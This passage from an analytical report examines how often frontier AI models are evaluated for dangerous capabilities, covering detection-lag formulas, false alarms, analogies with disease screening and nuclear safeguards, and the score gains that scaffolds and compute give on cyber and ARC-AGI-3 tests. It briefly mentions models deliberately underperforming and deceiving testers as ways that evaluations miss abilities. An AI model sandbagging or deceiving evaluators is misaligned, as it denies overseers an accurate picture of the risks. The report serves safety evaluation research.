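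*Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) described a more direct approach that Google DeepMind tried, and warned that very little such work existed. When a model failed a task, researchers could break the task into parts and count how many the model completed. They could also have a person choose the best of several next steps the model proposed, or measure how likely the model was to produce a human-written solution. They used these methods to estimate how many bits of help the model needed, where choosing the best of eight options counts as three bits. They hoped this number would fall steadily from one model to the next, which would let them predict when a model would succeed unaided.

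A long task shows why partial measures are so useful. If a task has 32 independent steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task in 0.9³² ≈ 3% of attempts. The completion rate rises to 19% at 95% per step, 38% at 97%, and 72% at 99%. Someone who counts only full completions will see almost no successes for a long time and then a rapid rise, although per-step reliability has improved by only a few percentage points.

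AISI has a test of this length called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The test simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The steps form nine milestones, and a model may use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

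On The Last Ones, one of AISI's two ranges, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier checkpoint had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Judged by completions, Opus 4.6 had no ability and Mythos Preview had a good deal, but the average number of steps rose only from half of the total to about two-thirds.

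If the steps were independent and equally hard, a completion rate of 30% would mean the model got each step right 96.3% of the time, and 60% would mean 98.4%. The newer checkpoint may therefore have been only slightly more reliable on each step than the old one. Each checkpoint had ten attempts, so luck could also explain the difference.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completes 16 on average before its first failure would need about 95.4% reliability per step and would finish about 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but finished none of its ten attempts, which would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 30% of its attempts, compared with a predicted 46%. Both results would make sense if a few steps were much harder than the rest, but the samples are too small to tell. If such steps exist, a model can be stuck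 at one for months and then finish the whole task soon after getting past it.

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, simulates a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range had taken five months to build, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

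On graded tests, the difference between the same models looks much more gradual. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the challenges it rates easy, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top grade. These are large gains, but an evaluator would have known that Sol could already do some of this work.

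The Zero Energy result also has weaknesses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range had no human defenders, that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI's forecast may have failed partly because the range was easier than its designers thought.

The difference between broad and narrow measures also appears outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says Epoch estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI, using an internal version, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That growth is fairly steady. Epoch AI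 did find a clear acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but it may have been weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is a single benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, put the best model's score at 0.5% around the benchmark's launch in March 2026. On the harness the foundation uses for like-for-like comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. A developer that tested at the launch and again six months later would have missed almost the entire rise as it happened.

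Even this rise looks steadier in log-odds. Scores on a fixed benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between. Converting each score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), straightens such a curve. The three ARC-AGI-3 scores become −5.3, −0.8 and +0.5, a gain of roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three scores from two companies' models can't establish a law, and nobody in March could have known the slope from a score of 0.5%. But they show how a nearly constant rate of improvement in log-odds can take a benchmark score from almost zero to more than half in under six months.

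The sudden results are still real, because someone who can complete only most of the steps towards a weapon can't build it. When harm requires every step, the danger rises as steeply as the all-or-nothing score. By Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, evaluators can see this rise coming, but only if they measure performance on the individual steps as well as the whole task.

### Do the lesser abilities come first?

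Abilities probably appear in at least some order. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Many dangerous projects include easier tasks, and a model that can't do those tasks has little chance of completing the whole project.

The record in cybersecurity supports this, because less serious results came first and were accurate warnings of what followed. OpenAI assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at its High threshold before concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. Models from two companies broke into AISI's weakly defended network before any model broke into the hardened one.

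They would have had little time to act. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by 7 August, 122 days later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. That is shorter than a six-month test interval, even without counting the time needed for testing and response. A developer that tested every six months, and waited for its own results to confirm the precursor, could easily have been in the scenario in which tests are too infrequent. The warning and the danger also came from different companies, so a developer that watched only its own models might have had even less notice.

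Choosing a precursor is hard because people and models don't find the same things difficult. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones (17% against 14%), and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. An evaluator who treated success on the easy challenges as an early warning, and expected success on the hard ones much later, would have been wrong about the order. Evaluators could reduce this problem by basing precursors on the order in which past models gained capabilities, but those records are short and may not hold for a model trained in a new way.

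*Declare and Justify* requires a precursor to be necessary for the dangerous ability, but a model that reaches the same end by a method no human would use may never need it. On Zero Energy, AISI saw models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which they had not done in its earlier ranges. This makes it less safe to assume that a model will attack a network by the steps its testers have listed, though it doesn't show that the models skipped a precursor.

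### Months, computation or ability?

A schedule also needs a unit for measuring the interval between evaluations. Effective compute seems better than months because it rises with the amount of work developers do, but it has to include everything that improves a model. METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed about 80% of it, with much uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. A trigger based on raw training computation would not have made evaluations more frequent, so each interval would have covered almost twice as much progress as before. Anthropic's old definition of effective compute would in principle have caught the change, because it was based on performance, but only on the tasks in its weighted mix.

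That mix could also hide a gain in one narrow skill, and models are much better at some skills than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to users.

An evaluation schedule based on months or training computation doesn't account for what people spend on running a model. AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. It cost $168 and took 15 hours, compared with $429 and 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the danger depends on what an attacker can afford, a fall in price can make it arrive sooner even if the best score stays the same.

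Scheduled testing can still work if the developer shortens the interval when the pace rises. A seven-month doubling time gives 1.8× growth over six months. To hold growth between rounds at that level, a developer would have to test every 3.4 months if the doubling time fell to four months, and every two and a half months if it fell to 89 days. The developer would also have to speed up testing and response in the same proportion. That is harder than changing the schedule, because Anthropic had already lengthened its interval from three months to six so that its staff could test properly.

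## How late is a dangerous ability likely to be noticed?

In the invented example of a detection lag, the first evaluation round after the crossing found the new ability. A real round may miss it, and the lag then lasts until a later round finds it.

### The simplest estimate

Suppose a developer holds a round every T months, and a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any moment between two rounds. The wait for the next round then averages T/2. Suppose also that each round detects the ability with probability p, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The number of rounds needed is like the number of coin tosses before the first head, and its average is 1/p. The first of those rounds comes T/2 after the crossing, on average, and each of the remaining 1/p − 1 rounds adds another T. The expected lag is

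T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If a full round of tests runs every six months and has a 50% chance of catching a crossing each time, the expected lag is 6 × (2 − 0.5) = 9 months. A light test run every month with only a 20% chance has an expected lag of 1 × (5 − 0.5) = 4.5 months. The two lags would be equal if the light test's chance fell to about 10.5%. Very long lags are also rarer with the light test. A year after the crossing, there is a 25% chance that both full rounds have missed it, but only a 7% chance that all twelve light tests have.

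Epidemiologists reached a similar conclusion about Covid-19, that testing more often can matter more than using a more sensitive test. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* modelled a college of 5,000 students over an 80-day semester. Testing students every three days with a test that caught 70% of infections resulted in 379 infections, compared with 1,118 for weekly testing with a test that caught 90%. *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening* makes the same argument in general terms. The amount of virus grows exponentially after infection, so someone with too little for a cheap test to detect may have enough a few days later.

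AI abilities grow over months, so a weak test can delay detection by months. *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency* treats a test as having a sharp limit, below which it never detects an infection and above which it always does. Suppose a light AI test works the same way and finds an ability only once it reaches four times the threshold level. If the ability doubles every four months, it takes eight months to grow from the threshold to that level. Monthly testing adds an average wait of half a month, for an average lag of 8.5 months. A full round of tests every six months that could detect the ability right at the threshold would have an average lag of three months.

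### Misses that repeat

The formula also assumes that each round has an independent chance of detecting the ability. That is reasonable if a model fails a test through bad luck, for example because it had only a few attempts. But a test that misses an ability because of poor elicitation will probably miss it again. If testers had repeated the original CyberSecEval 2 test on GPT-4 Turbo every month, they would have kept getting scores of around 5% until someone changed the scaffold.

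If a test finds some abilities more easily than others, the expected lag depends on the average of 1/p, which is larger than 1 divided by the average p. Suppose the monthly test has a 35% chance of catching each ability in one half of the dangerous abilities and a 5% chance of catching each ability in the other half. Its average chance is still 20%, but the expected lag is 2.4 months for the first half and 19.5 months for the second. The overall average is 10.9 months, so the monthly test is now slower than the full round, which has a nine-month lag.

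Full rounds have the same problem. If their chance of success is 75% for half of the abilities and 25% for the rest, the expected lag rises from 9 months to 13. Light tests probably suffer more, because they tend to rely on one standard set-up, while a full round can try several. If neither kind of test can find an ability, the lag has no limit.

Cancer researchers have estimated how often misses repeat. A common screening test for bowel cancer looks for blood in the stool, but some adenomas, the growths that can turn into cancer, may not bleed for years. Van der Meulen, Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues (2016), in *Nonbleeding adenomas*, simulated a Dutch trial of repeated screening. Without repeated misses, the simulation found more adenomas in the second round than the trial had. To match the trial, they had to assume that the test systematically missed 26% of advanced adenomas and 73%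 of less advanced ones.

Allowing for repeated misses reduced the screening programme's estimated long-term effect only modestly, from a 59.0% fall in bowel cancer deaths to a 55.2% fall. This is probably because many adenomas become easier to detect as they advance, so later tests are more likely to find them. A dangerous ability in an AI model with fixed weights doesn't become easier to detect over time, although it might in the model's successors.

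AI evaluators could make a similar check by running the same round twice on an unchanged model. If misses are independent, the second round should find some of what the first one missed. If it finds nothing new, either the first round found everything or both rounds missed the same things, and evaluators would need a different method to find out which.

### The cost of false alarms

More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Using data from almost three million breast screening examinations, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* that over ten years of digital mammography, 56.3% of women screened annually would be called back at least once when they did not have cancer, compared with 38.1% of those screened every two years. In return, fewer cancers may appear between screenings. *Benefits and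 harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* reports that this happened in 0.07% of women screened annually and 0.15% of those screened every two years, but calls this evidence very uncertain.

If an AI test gives a false alarm with probability f each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 5%, the chance over a year is about 10% with two tests and 46% with monthly tests.

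Most alarms may also be false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is above the threshold, and the light test detects 20% of real crossings but raises a false alarm for 5% of models below the threshold. It then raises a true alarm 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2) and a false one 4.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05), so fewer than a third of its alarms are real. Following up an alarm takes staff away from other work and may mean a pause. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced its finding 25 days after it announced a pause.

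Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, warn that staff on a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then work to justify the dismissal. If two-thirds of alarms are false, staff who dismiss them will usually be right, which makes the habit hard to break. When they dismiss a true alarm, the detection lag may be short, but the developer still treats the model as safe.

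### A model with many levels of danger

The simple formula treats an ability as either present or absent. Bova, Di Stefano and Han, of Teesside University, instead place all dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity. An AI model's true position on the scale, Y, rises over time, and nobody can observe it directly. Each test checks for a particular level on the scale. They assume that tests for levels above Y always come back negative, so there are no false alarms.

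Tests for levels below Y can also fail to find anything. The test sensitivity function, r(u), describes how good the tests are at each level u. The tests succeed with probability r(u) du in a very thin slice of the scale of width du. The function is high at levels that testers cover well and zero where they have no working test.

Evaluators take the highest level they detect, ŷ, as their estimate of the danger. For ŷ to be no higher than some level x, the tests must have missed in every slice between x and Y. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives the distribution of the estimate:

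P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to Y

The bias is the average estimate minus the true level, E[ŷ] − Y. Since there are no false alarms, it can't be above zero. (The paper calls it positive, presumably referring to its size.) If L is the danger threshold, the chance that evaluators have noticed the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from L to Y

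The expected threshold lag follows from this once one specifies how fast Y rises.

In the simplest case, sensitivity is a constant k. The chance that evaluators have noticed the crossing is then 1 − exp(−k(Y − L)), where Y is the true level of danger and L is the threshold. The average estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the true level. If k = 0.5, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one unit a month, the average estimate is only 3.2 when the model reaches the threshold. The chance that evaluators have noticed the crossing is 39% after one month, 78% after three and 92% after five.

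Bova and colleagues assume that results persist as long as the tests stay the same. Under this assumption, a test that missed an ability will miss it again, and only tests for newly reached levels provide information. In the example, if progress stopped one unit above the threshold, there would be a 61% chance that evaluators never noticed the threshold had been crossed, however often they repeated the tests.

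It is easy to add a schedule to this model. If danger rises by v units a month and the developer tests every T months, the expected lag with constant sensitivity is

1/(kv) + T/2

Testing more often reduces only the second term. With v = 1, a thorough suite with k = 0.5 has an expected lag of five months if the developer runs it every six months. A light suite with k = 0.1 has an expected lag of 10.5 months even if the developer runs it monthly. The simplest estimate gives the opposite result. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on whether tests miss the ability by chance, which more attempts can overcome, or because the method is poor and has to be replaced.

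A lag measured in months can mislead. Faster progress shortens the first term of the formula, because the model takes less time to reach the level at which a test can detect the ability. But the model is just as far above the threshold at that point as it would be with slower progress, and it is further above by the next round of evaluations.

### Gaps in the tests

Bova and colleagues simulated danger rising by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They compared a strong test suite with a weaker one, a quarter as sensitive. Their published results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. They then cut both suites' sensitivity to 0.1 for danger levels above 6, to represent evaluators who lacked the resources to build tests for more severe dangers.

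| Test coverage | Suite | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average lag if noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even across the scale | Strong | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Even across the scale | Weak | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Poor above level 6 | Strong | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Poor above level 6 | Weak | 40% | 1.27 steps |
| Poor above level 6, with the threshold inside the poorly tested range | Either | More than 80% | About 1 step |

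For the weak suite, the average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when the tests get worse, because the average includes only crossings that evaluators notice, and with worse tests they rarely notice the late ones. A developer that judged its tests by the lags it knew about could therefore conclude that they had improved. If a missed crossing is instead counted as unnoticed for all five steps to the top of the scale, the average rises from 1.8 steps to 2.8.

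The simulation also covered the opposite arrangement, with poor tests up to level 6 and good ones above it. The expected lag was then about one step longer than with even coverage. The good tests would almost certainly detect the crossing eventually, but evaluators would have very little warning, since their average estimate would be about 1.1 when the true danger reached 5. If there are no tests around the threshold, the chance of detecting the crossing stays at zero until the model reaches the next level that has tests.

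Competition between developers could create such gaps. In another simulation, funding for new tests starts high and then falls quickly under market pressure. The estimates improve at first, while the early tests still cover new models' abilities, but fall far behind just after the threshold. Bova and colleagues consider this pattern especially dangerous because people could conclude from the early success that they understand the risks well.

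### Where to put the next test

A developer with a limited budget could concentrate its testing on dangers just beyond what its models can already do. Bova and colleagues found that estimates of the models' abilities then fall steadily further behind their actual abilities. Evaluators choose what to test next based on their current estimate, which is already too low, so they aim too low again and the errors accumulate.

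If evaluators concentrate on the threshold instead and it is far away, they won't see models approaching it, and the developer may take this as a reason to spend less on tests or to speed up development. Harm may also be possible below the threshold if the developer set it too high. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, which tracks progress and limits the delay in noticing that a model has reached the threshold. They also suggest that evaluators write down in advance what results a new test should give if their estimates are accurate, and what results it should give if those estimates are too low.

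This advice is sensible, but the single scale is a serious weakness. Help with biological weapons and skill at hacking have no natural order, and a developer can be well prepared for one but miss the other. Even within one field, people may rank the levels wrongly, as happened with Irregular's graded cyber challenges. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the greatest risks may come from combinations of abilities, such as planning over long periods and deceiving testers, but they leave a model with several scales to future work.

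The model also treats misses at different levels as independent. In practice, the tests in a suite often share a scaffold, and a fault in it could affect all of them. If there is a 10% chance of such a fault, even the strong suite with even coverage has a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing, compared with almost zero in the model.

Nobody has measured the sensitivities either. Bova and colleagues considered estimating them from published tests by METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people in pursuit of their own goals. They concluded this would be difficult because real tests can give false positives and may miss more or less often as models improve. If a model deliberately underperformed, sensitivity would also fall at the levels where it matters most. The lags in the table are therefore illustrations and not a sound basis for setting a schedule. The effects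 of gaps are more reliable because they depend mainly on where the tests are.

Evaluators could estimate sensitivity by comparing how capable older models seemed in their first round of evaluation with what people later got the same weights to do. This would require many models and consistent records, and it would still miss any abilities that nobody has found.

### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

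The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem. It has to notice if a country secretly diverts nuclear material to make a bomb, but its inspectors can't always be present. It therefore starts by estimating how quickly a country could turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon, which is called the conversion time. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that the country has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made all the other parts.

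Under the IAEA rule quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The inspection goals are rounder figures:

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
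| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals apply to a significant quantity of material, which is enough that the agency cannot rule out a country making a bomb from it. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For the most dangerous material, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so a fully prepared country could in principle finish the metal parts before inspectors noticed.

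Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, describe a split between experts who wanted faster detection and those who wanted more sensitive detection. The choice between light tests and full rounds is similar. FDD (2017), a US think tank, notes that in practice the IAEA gives more weight to its check, usually annual, that no significant quantity is missing than to its timeliness goals. Missing a timeliness goal is not in itself evidence that a country has diverted anything. AI developers could likewise treat a late test as a gap in their knowledge about the model.

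An equivalent for AI would need a conversion time, meaning the time between when a model gains an ability and when someone could cause severe harm with it. Under assumptions as pessimistic as the IAEA's, the attacker would already have access to the model, equipment and a good scaffold. For cyberattacks, the conversion time could be less than a day, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the Zero Energy range took 15 hours. Full evaluation rounds cannot be scheduled often enough to catch an ability that quickly, so the developer would have to find it before attackers could use the model. The conversion time for biological weapons would probably be longer, because an attacker has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, but experts would need to estimate it.

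Inspectors also have an advantage over AI evaluators because they can weigh plutonium. The agency's cameras and seals can then show that nobody has moved it while the inspectors were away, so the measurement still holds. A developer can similarly show that a model's weights have not changed, but a new scaffold can still make the old evaluation result obsolete.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are the closest thing to a timeliness goal in the company policies, because they are set with the next test in mind. The company says it may test more often, or move the thresholds, if progress makes its safety buffer too small. It doesn't say how large the buffer is, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the company 10% for evaluation frequency.

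A usable goal would also include a probability. The IAEA can set a required chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material within a given period. A developer could similarly aim for a 90% chance of noticing a crossing within 90 days. If misses were independent, the developer would need four full rounds of testing in that period, each with a 50% chance of success. That is one about every three weeks, and each round takes around two weeks. A light test with a 20% chance of success would have to run eleven times, or about every eight days. If each light test had a 5% false alarm rate, there would be a 43% chance of at least one false alarm every 90 days. If more than 10% of dangerous abilities are undetectable with the developer's methods, testing more often can't meet the goal.

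## How much more can be drawn from a model that has already been tested?

Better methods might help where more frequent testing can't. Evaluators can measure how much those methods matter by retesting a model. If its weights haven't changed, any lasting rise in its score comes from how they use it.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared such gains across many published experiments. It expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same benchmark improvement. This is much the same ratio as in Anthropic's old definition of effective compute. Most of the methods surveyed had a CEG of more than 5, and some exceeded 20.

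### Five ways to improve a finished model

The table gives one example of each method from the survey. The last column is a rough guide to who could use the method today.

| Method | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost per answer | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10× | Any user |
| Tools | A calculator, search engine and calendar | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged | Any programmer |
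| More computation | Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200× | Anyone who can pay |
| Fine-tuning | Training on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | More than 22 | 0.04% | Unchanged | Anyone with the weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Several agents | Copies that propose and criticise steps | More than 10 | None | 80× | Any programmer |

Prompting needs no technical skill. Reasoning models now work step by step without being prompted to, so tests of these models already include part of the gain that prompting used to provide.

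Tools help most when a model would otherwise have to guess. In the survey's example, a small model with a calculator and a search engine answered questions of fact and arithmetic better than GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The small model's developers had to fine-tune it to use each tool, but a recent model can make its own. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Astra could run code while playing puzzle games. In a maze with guards, Astra wrote a route-finder, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. If testers give a model one general tool, it may therefore build several specialised ones.

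A user can use extra computation by letting the model work for longer or by asking it to try several times. Several attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one worked. In the survey's example, a second model trained to grade solutions chose the best of 100 answers to each mathematics problem.

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At those rates, fine-tuning it would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. Good training data can be harder to get than computation. One project that taught a model to check mathematical reasoning used 800,000 human judgements of single steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours even at five seconds each. A model can produce its own training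 data when a computer can mark the answers. In the coding example, the model wrote puzzles, solved them, ran the solutions and trained on the ones that worked. Many hacking tasks can also be marked automatically, but laboratory biology mostly can't.

There is little evidence about how much several agents can gain by working together. The estimate in the table comes from LATS, a system in which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming benchmark. LATS explores five options at each of eight steps and calls the model twice for each option, which accounts for the 80-fold increase in model calls. This is closer to one model checking its own attempts than to a team dividing up a long job, so it provides little evidence about what hundreds of agents could do together.

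Most of these methods need only ordinary access to a model, and people with little expertise can use software that others have built. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. In RAND's earlier study of models from 2025, AI assistance made no statistically significant difference and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. But both the models and the software around them changed between the studies, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

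### How far to trust the estimates

The compute-equivalent gains are not reliable enough to use directly as a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a new method tend to choose benchmarks on which it does well. A huge gain may also mean only that extra training does little to improve scores on that benchmark. For one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, and they regard some estimates of this kind as implausibly high. Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning was much lower with a different family of models.

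Davidson and colleagues also suspect that each further method adds less when combined with others than it would alone, but they found too few experiments to say how much less.

Even a fivefold gain, the low end of the range, equals nearly nine months of progress if effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's current policy. A single new method that improved a dangerous skill that much would use up most of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's original policy before the company did any more training.

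### What raised GPT-4 Turbo's score

Project Naptime is a clearer case because the same researchers ran both the old and new methods. In the original version of CyberSecEval 2, a model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single string that would exploit its flaw, which left no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically difficult because human researchers form a hypothesis, test it and try again.

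Their harness gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. It let the model reason at length, checked each solution automatically and allowed several independent attempts of up to 16 steps.

The benchmark gives partial credit, so GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on the buffer overflow tests was a rise in its average score. Barnett and Thiergart incorrectly describe it as a rise in the share of flaws exploited. When Glazunov and Brand repeated the original test, the model scored only 2%, and they saw only partial solutions with the original prompt, even over repeated attempts. With Naptime, the model reached 100% within ten attempts, which does mean full marks on every problem.

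With the original prompt, 20 attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 20%, so more attempts alone did not produce the gain. The gain was smaller on a second set of tests, where the model had to crash a program. Naptime reached 76% within 20 attempts, but some problems had an easy, unintended solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score was 55%, compared with 32% for the original prompt with the same number of attempts.

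The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing on the buffer overflows, scoring 19% after 20 attempts with the original prompt and 21% with Naptime. An evaluator who had tried Naptime only on this model would have concluded that it hardly worked. Smaller models had trouble using several tools in sequence, and they also did worse because the prompt didn't include an instruction to look for a vulnerability. When the researchers added that instruction in one sentence, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

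### How much computation the test allows

Some of the largest recent gains came from letting models work longer. The UK institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used deliberately simple methods to do this. It gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per task, had a model summarise earlier work once it passed 130,000 tokens, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. A separate model ended the run if it judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

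According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. This sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget could therefore underestimate its model's capabilities by more than a year of progress.

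Testing with a small token budget also understates the growth rate. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Shortening the 4.7-month doubling time in proportion would give 2.9 months and raise the buffer for a nine-month cycle from 3.8 to more than 8. This conversion is rough because AISI fitted the 4.7-month figure to a longer period.

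Longer tasks need more tokens, which explains both effects. In the two sets of tasks that AISI examined, an agent used millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and would need billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones only the newest models could have finished. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

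Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computation budget. Evaluators probably need to allow much more computation for hacking tests than for written questions about biology.

### Two scores on the same day

On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

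The model, the puzzles and the date were the same, so the gap can't be progress over time. It shows how much of Astra's ability the Standard harness left unused. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
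| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning effort settings, maximum and high, but this explains very little of the gap. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100 for the Standard run.

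OpenAI had found a similar effect in its previous model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores*, which the company published in July, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public puzzles when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game again. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make it more believable.

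People soon mixed up the two kinds of result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness the improvement was still very large, but it was 55 points rather than 92.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a bigger effect from another harness. It gives that score for Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test. Strands Agents is describing its own software, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, an older model could already do nearly everything that made Astra's result look new.

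Evaluators need scores from both a fixed harness and the best available one. A fixed harness shows whether one model is better than another, so it suits tracking trends. The best available harness gives a better idea of what someone could do with the model today, so evaluators should use its score to decide whether the model has reached a danger threshold. In this case, the better set-up isn't hard to find, because OpenAI uses the two settings in its own products and recommends them to customers.

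### Testing old models again

A developer can turn such comparisons into a regular programme:

1. Keep an old model's exact weights, along with the tasks, the scoring rules and a full record of the first test. The record should include the prompts, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts.
2. Repeat the original test without changes. If the score moves, chance or some change in the test is at work, and the developer needs to know how much before it credits a new method.
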